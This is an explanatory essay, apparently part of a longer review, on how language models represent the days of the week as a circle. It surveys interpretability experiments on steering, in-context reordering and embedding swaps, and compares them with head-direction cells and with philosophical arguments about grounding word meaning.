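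Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They ran the excerpts through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the vector at the weekday token in layer 28. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the circle and analysed the remaining 32,799. The points for each day were widely scattered. Their typical (root-mean-square) distance from the day's centre was 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. On a plot, the points from natural text seem to fill the gaps between the days.

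To find out where the scatter came from, they replaced the final weekday of each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven versions from each. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the points formed seven separate clusters. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together. It could also enlarge or shrink the circle, but did not systematically rotate it.

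Turning the circle by an angle *θ* moves each day by 2 sin(*θ*/2) radii. Even if rotation caused all of the remaining scatter of 0.23 radii, the typical turn would be only about 13 degrees, a quarter of the step from one day to the next. A full step would move each day by 0.87 radii.

However, few of these texts contain anything that would be expected to rotate the circle. In one excerpt, a spokesperson "told reporters on Tuesday", and nothing suggests that "Tuesday" has an unusual meaning. The result therefore shows that the circle's orientation is stable in ordinary use. This is closer to Taube and colleagues' finding that a cell's preferred direction was the same all over the floor of the cylinder than to the result of a cue rotation.

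The time of day seemed more likely to move the days around the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that words for early and late times shifted a day towards its neighbours, which suggested that the arcs between the days might represent the hours. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences that gave a clock time and then a day. Early times shifted the day towards the previous one and late times towards the next, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Remarks about the weather, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of a similar size.

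The plane of the weekdays contained only 0.2% of the variation among the hours, so the model represents the time of day mainly elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues also intervened on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday's vector up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by about a minute. An equally large push outside the ring, along the direction that separates early from late, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

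### Seven states or a continuous ring

Points between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. If so, a sentence that favours neither day should put the vector halfway along the arc between them. Gupta and colleagues varied how strongly sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" favoured one day. With evenly balanced sentences, the vector stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. For days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the full circle's, while the angle to the nearest day hardly changed. Five other sets of wordings gave the same pattern, although the clusters for neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly. Similarly, when a rat is between two identical cards, its bump is at one of two places rather than midway between them.

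Gupta and colleagues then measured how later layers respond to points that ordinary text does not produce. In layer 2, they moved the weekday's vector along a smooth curve drawn through the seven days. Small movements had little effect near a day but a large effect between days, so the output changed in seven steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, the later vector was 3.7 times as sensitive to movement along the curve between days as at them. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2.

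Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, had reported a smooth change in the same Llama model. They used questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", grouped the layer-28 vectors by correct answer, and fitted a curve through the group averages. When they moved the vector along this curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted steadily through Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving it in a straight line across the circle made the probability jump between non-adjacent days. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between the model's output distributions, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances.

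The two teams had moved different vectors. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the answer's vector near the end of the network, where a vector between two days almost directly splits the probability between them. Gupta and colleagues changed the vector of the weekday in the sentence near the start of the network, so the later layers could pull an in-between vector towards one day. When Gupta and colleagues tried both interventions on arithmetic questions like those of Wurgaft and colleagues, they found steps at the weekday token and a smooth change at the answer.

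The early intervention is the better test of what an in-between point represents, because it shows what the model does with that point. Near the output, even seven separate answers could produce a smooth mixture of probabilities. The early result, together with the results on time and uncertainty, favours seven separate states over a continuous ring. However, the scores for the weekday names themselves contribute much, but not all, of the stepped pattern, and researchers have not established that low sensitivity reliably marks the states a model normally uses. Weekdays are also discrete to begin with, so a circle of hues might behave differently.

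The symmetry argument applies to seven states as much as to a continuous ring, so something must anchor the circle either way.

### Giving the days a new order

A prompt can contradict what the model has learned about the days of the week. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, shuffled the seven days around a new ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of neighbouring pairs from it. At first, the model predicted calendar neighbours. It soon did so less often, and with more pairs it came to follow the new order.

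The prompt added a new ring inside the model without rotating the calendar circle. In layer 21, the calendar circle still occupied the first two principal components, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

However, the experiment changes which days are neighbours and cannot change the week's offset on the ring. Of the 5,040 ways to assign seven words to seven places on a ring, only 14 preserve every pair of neighbours in the calendar, and moving each day one place around is one of them. A prompt made only of neighbouring pairs would therefore look the same for this rotated week as for the ordinary one.

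The components could also be misread if the new order consists of jumps of two or three days, because a trace of that order could exist before the prompt. The waves that Karkada and colleagues derived for the months have counterparts for the week. A wave that goes round twice a week puts days that are three apart next to each other, and one that goes round three times does this for days that are two apart. But Park and colleagues also summed the squared distances between neighbours on the new ring. In the third and fourth components, this sum fell as the prompt grew longer, so the prompt probably did contribute to the arrangement.

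The result was clearer for words with no prior order, such as "apple" and "sand". In the deeper layers, the main components came to reflect the new arrangement. Park and colleagues then moved a word's first two components to another word's position on the ring. The model's top prediction was a valid neighbour of the new position 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the intervention.

A reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offers a simpler explanation of the model's success. Certain attention heads, which carry information between tokens, follow the rule that if B came after A earlier in the text, B should come after A again. Since consecutive words in the prompt are always neighbours, this rule produces correct answers without any map. Disabling these heads substantially degraded performance. Park and colleagues had found that the model's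 accuracy rose along a different curve from that of an idealised memoriser, which needs to see a word only once or twice. That is evidence against perfect copying, but imperfect copying might still explain the curve.

A model can represent a new arrangement without being able to use it well. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on grids and lines of unrelated words. The models predicted the next word well when they had to continue the sequence immediately, but struggled when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to answer afterwards, even though their vectors reflected the arrangement equally well. They also mostly failed to apply a rule such as "move two places down". An explicit list of coordinates helped a great deal, with some models exceeding 75% accuracy on a four-by-four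 grid. A plot of a rotated circle would therefore be weak evidence of a new offset unless later layers used the rotation.

Telling the model about the change may work better. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reports that an instruction such as "letter means mouse" makes the model more likely to end a sentence with "letter" where "mouse" would be natural. Averaged over 870 word pairs, the probability of the substitute word rose from 0% to 59%, and that of the original word fell from 18% to 2%.

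The pairs were ordinary words, but the method also suits the days of the week. A prompt could state that each day's name now means the following day, so that "Monday" means Tuesday and the weekend consists of "Friday" and "Saturday". If the model answered accordingly, one would still have to check the vectors. The circle has turned only if the vector for "Monday", placed after the instruction, has moved to where the vector for "Tuesday" was. If the vectors have not moved, later layers must be correcting for the new meanings.

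*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tests whether models trained only on text can connect words for directions and colours to a world outside language, including rotated versions of it. A model that only remembers which way "north" usually lies will fail in a rotated world, but one that has learned the relations among the directions can do better, because any two labels that aren't opposite each other fix all the others on a circle. Patel and Pavlick found that a model could learn the words they taught it and appeared to generalise to several others. They suggest that text alone may provide enough structure for a small amount of further data to connect that structure to the world.

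Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained models on arithmetic in which the same token stood for different elements in different sequences. The models reached near-perfect accuracy, partly by copying earlier answers and by recognising the element that leaves others unchanged. They could not rely on a fixed circle of tokens because no token kept its place. Stable circles like the one for weekdays may depend on words keeping their meanings throughout training.

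### Exchanging the token vectors

Someone with access to a model's embedding table could move the labels directly by giving the token "Monday" the row that belonged to "Tuesday", "Tuesday" the row that belonged to "Wednesday", and so on around the week. The seven vectors stay the same, but each word now selects the next day's original vector. The same exchange is possible in the unembedding table. The following table lists the answers expected from a model that answered both questions correctly before the change and is otherwise unchanged.

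| Table with exchanged rows | "Which day is two days after Monday?" | "On which day does the weekend begin?" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Wednesday | Saturday |
| Embedding only | Thursday | Saturday |
| Unembedding only | Tuesday | Friday |
| Both | Wednesday | Friday |

When both the embedding and output tables change, "Monday" selects Tuesday's vector, the model works out Thursday, and Thursday's output row now belongs to "Wednesday", so the two exchanges cancel. The question about the weekend reveals them because it contains no weekday for the embedding to shift. Some models use one set of vectors for both input and output, so only the last row of the table applies to them.

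Engels and colleagues' intervention moved the state, as turning a rat's head does. Exchanging all seven rows instead changes which state goes with which word, which is the change of offset that a cue-rotation experiment tests for. We can describe this as turning the circle or as moving the labels, depending on the reference. Relative to the weekday names, every point has moved by a seventh of a turn, but relative to "weekend" only the names have moved.

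### Stating the date

A date in the prompt changes how the weekday circle lines up with a second set of positions counted from the present, such as "yesterday", "today" and "tomorrow". If the prompt states that today is Monday, "tomorrow" means Tuesday and "yesterday" means Sunday. If it states that today is Wednesday, all three words should move two days forward, while the weekday circle stays where it is. The weekday of "today" is the offset between the two.

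One could test this by changing the stated day by two, asking about several relative days, and checking whether every answer moves by two, which is like recording several cells at once. If only some answers move, they don't all depend on a single present day in the model.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found a failure of this kind in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They measured which year a model treats as current, both by asking it directly and by inferring the year from verb tense. To infer it, they gave the model phrases such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "is". The year implied by tense is the first for which the past tense is less likely than the present or future. In 13 models not yet trained to follow instructions, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

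van Adrichem and colleagues then stated the current year in the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation, and tried 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A small model that they had fine-tuned with such prompts gave the stated year 94.6% of the time when asked directly. The year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7% of cases and never left the range from 2019 to 2030. The best result for verb tense among the other models they tried was 53.3%, from a model that gave the stated year every time when asked. Editing the weights that connect years with tenses moved the implied year to within six years of the target in all eight tests, but it hardly affected the direct answer.

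This would be like a cue rotation in which one group of cells followed the card while another stayed put. Weekdays may work better. Training data stop at a particular year, which gives the model a default present, but people write on all seven days of the week, so a stated weekday would have less of a default to overcome.

### Landmark, token and date compared

| | Landmark | Token | Date in the prompt |
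|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the anchor | Learned connections from visual neurons to the ring | The embedding and unembedding tables | A statement in the text |
| When | Within minutes in the fly, as it turns near the landmark | During training | When the model reads it |
| What resets it | Experience of the landmark at a new angle | More training, or editing the tables | A new date |
| Effect of ambiguity or conflict | The ring may switch between two offsets | Other words can settle the meaning, as with "May" | Different tasks may imply different dates |
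| How much one cue fixes | The whole ring, given turn signals | One day | Every relative day, if they share one "today" |
| What it fixes | Which way the animal faces now | Which point is Monday | Which day it is now |

For the landmark, the table covers the slow learning that sets up the connections, but not how a familiar landmark corrects the bump, which happens much faster. A token's embedding row resembles these connections. When the fly sees the bar on its left, the connections favour one place on its ring, and when the model receives "Monday", the row selects one point on its circle. Both the connections and the row are learned and last until something changes them.

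But unlike the weekday circle, the fly's ring also keeps its state between sightings of a landmark. Gupta and colleagues found that the weekday circle shrank to about a tenth of its radius at the tokens after the weekday token. The model does not need to carry the day forward, because attention can retrieve it from the earlier token. Its circle therefore cannot drift as a rat's ring does in the dark, so there is no drift for a landmark to correct.

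The date is a closer match to a visible landmark because it comes from outside the model, concerns the present, and can change without new learning. It still depends on token anchoring, since "today is Monday" can set the present day only if "Monday" already has a meaning. The comparison is weaker as time passes, because turn signals keep a rat's bump up to date when the landmark is out of sight, while a date at the top of a long conversation stays the same after midnight unless later text corrects it.

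### From the word to the day

Token anchoring connects a point on the circle with the word "Monday", but it is less clear whether this makes the point represent Mondays themselves. The question is hardest to answer for text-bound models, whose inputs and outputs are text and which are trained only on text and human ratings of their answers.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) starts from a story by Bender and Koller (2020). Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually replies in place of one of the islanders. Bender and Koller argue that although its replies may be sensible, the octopus cannot mean coconuts by "coconut", because nothing connects the signal to coconuts for it. By the same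 reasoning, it could learn that "Tuesday" tends to follow "Monday" without being able to represent a Monday.

One answer is that the circle of weekdays is connected to the week because the two have the same structure. Williams considers this too quick, because matching structures are easy to find and a match with the world may be a side effect of a match with language. For example, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) found that the vectors for colour words in text-only models partly mirror the similarities among the colours. But people's use of colour words mirrors those similarities too, so the models may rely only on patterns of words. This alternative explanation is especially strong for calendar words, because Karkada and colleagues derived the month circle from word counts alone.

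Williams therefore applies Shea's two requirements, that later processing must respond to the relations among the states and that success at the task must depend on the match. The weekday circle may not meet the first requirement. The interventions of Engels and colleagues show that the model responds to where a point lies, but Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by adding numbers rather than moving around the circle. The model's numbers for the days are a better candidate, since adding 2 to one corresponds to going two days forward, and the model does perform the addition.

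A model's standard of success depends on its training. Initial training rewards predicting the next token. Later training often uses human ratings, which can reward true answers. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people have heard about it. A model that still gives "Warsaw" as the capital correctly predicts what people would write but gets the fact wrong.

A real case of this kind involving weekdays occurred at the end of 2011, when Samoa moved to the other side of the international date line and skipped a Friday. Before the change, noon on Monday in Sydney was still Sunday in Samoa; afterwards, it was Monday there too. The order of the days stayed the same, but Samoa's week shifted by one day relative to places that did not move. A model trained on text from before the change would still answer "Sunday", which would correctly predict that text but be wrong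 about Samoa now.

Williams proposes adjusting a model's internal states to fit either the world or the word statistics more closely, then comparing how much each adjustment improves performance, to find out which match the model uses. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) did part of this with places. Pushing a city's vector away from its true coordinates made two models worse at naming the city's country. Williams objects that these models had learned only to predict text, so their answers should have been judged by probability rather than truth. Chen, Gan and colleagues also did not compare the effect with that of disturbing the match to word statistics.

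The experiment would be hard to run on weekdays because the structure of the words is so close to that of the days. One difference is that the days are evenly spaced in time, while the gaps between them on the model's circle are uneven. Researchers could make the gaps equal and check whether the model's answers improve. But if Gupta and colleagues are right that small movements near a day have little effect, the answers might not change, whichever structure the model uses.

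A more direct argument that words are enough relies on the people who use them. The model's state correlates with the word "Monday", and speakers connect that word with Mondays. Williams mentions such an indirect link, but points out that people constantly talk about things that are absent, past or imaginary. A journalist who writes that someone "told reporters on Tuesday" probably does so on or soon after that Tuesday, but a list of opening hours that begins with "Monday" doesn't show when anyone wrote it. If content requires a correlation between the word and the day people write it, that correlation is strong in some texts and missing in others.

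A defender can reply that this is the wrong correlation to look for. "The office opens on Monday" is about Mondays no matter when someone writes it, because English speakers use the word for that day. People can talk about cities they know only from books, and a model's words might likewise get their meaning from other speakers. This view also fits weekdays better than coconuts, since a day is a Monday only because people have kept count and agree to call it one.

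This is a good argument about the words in the model's output, but it does not show what the model's internal states represent. The word "Monday" on a printed calendar also refers to Mondays, and a calendar has no internal representations. We still need to know what the model's internal states do and what counts as success for them.

Later training can affect what a model's state represents. Suppose people rate a model's answers to questions such as "What day of the week was 5 March 2024?" and reward only the correct answer, Tuesday. The state that leads to "Tuesday" then helps the model succeed because it corresponds to actual Tuesdays. On Shea's theory, this is a reason to think the state represents the day as well as the word. The case is weaker for a model that has learned only to predict text. Williams allows that such a model might represent the world as a step towards predicting words,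 but leaves it to further experiments to determine whether any does.

Many current models are no longer limited to text and can process images, check a clock or act through other software. If such a model books a table for the wrong Monday, it has made a mistake about the day itself, even if it used the word "Monday" correctly.
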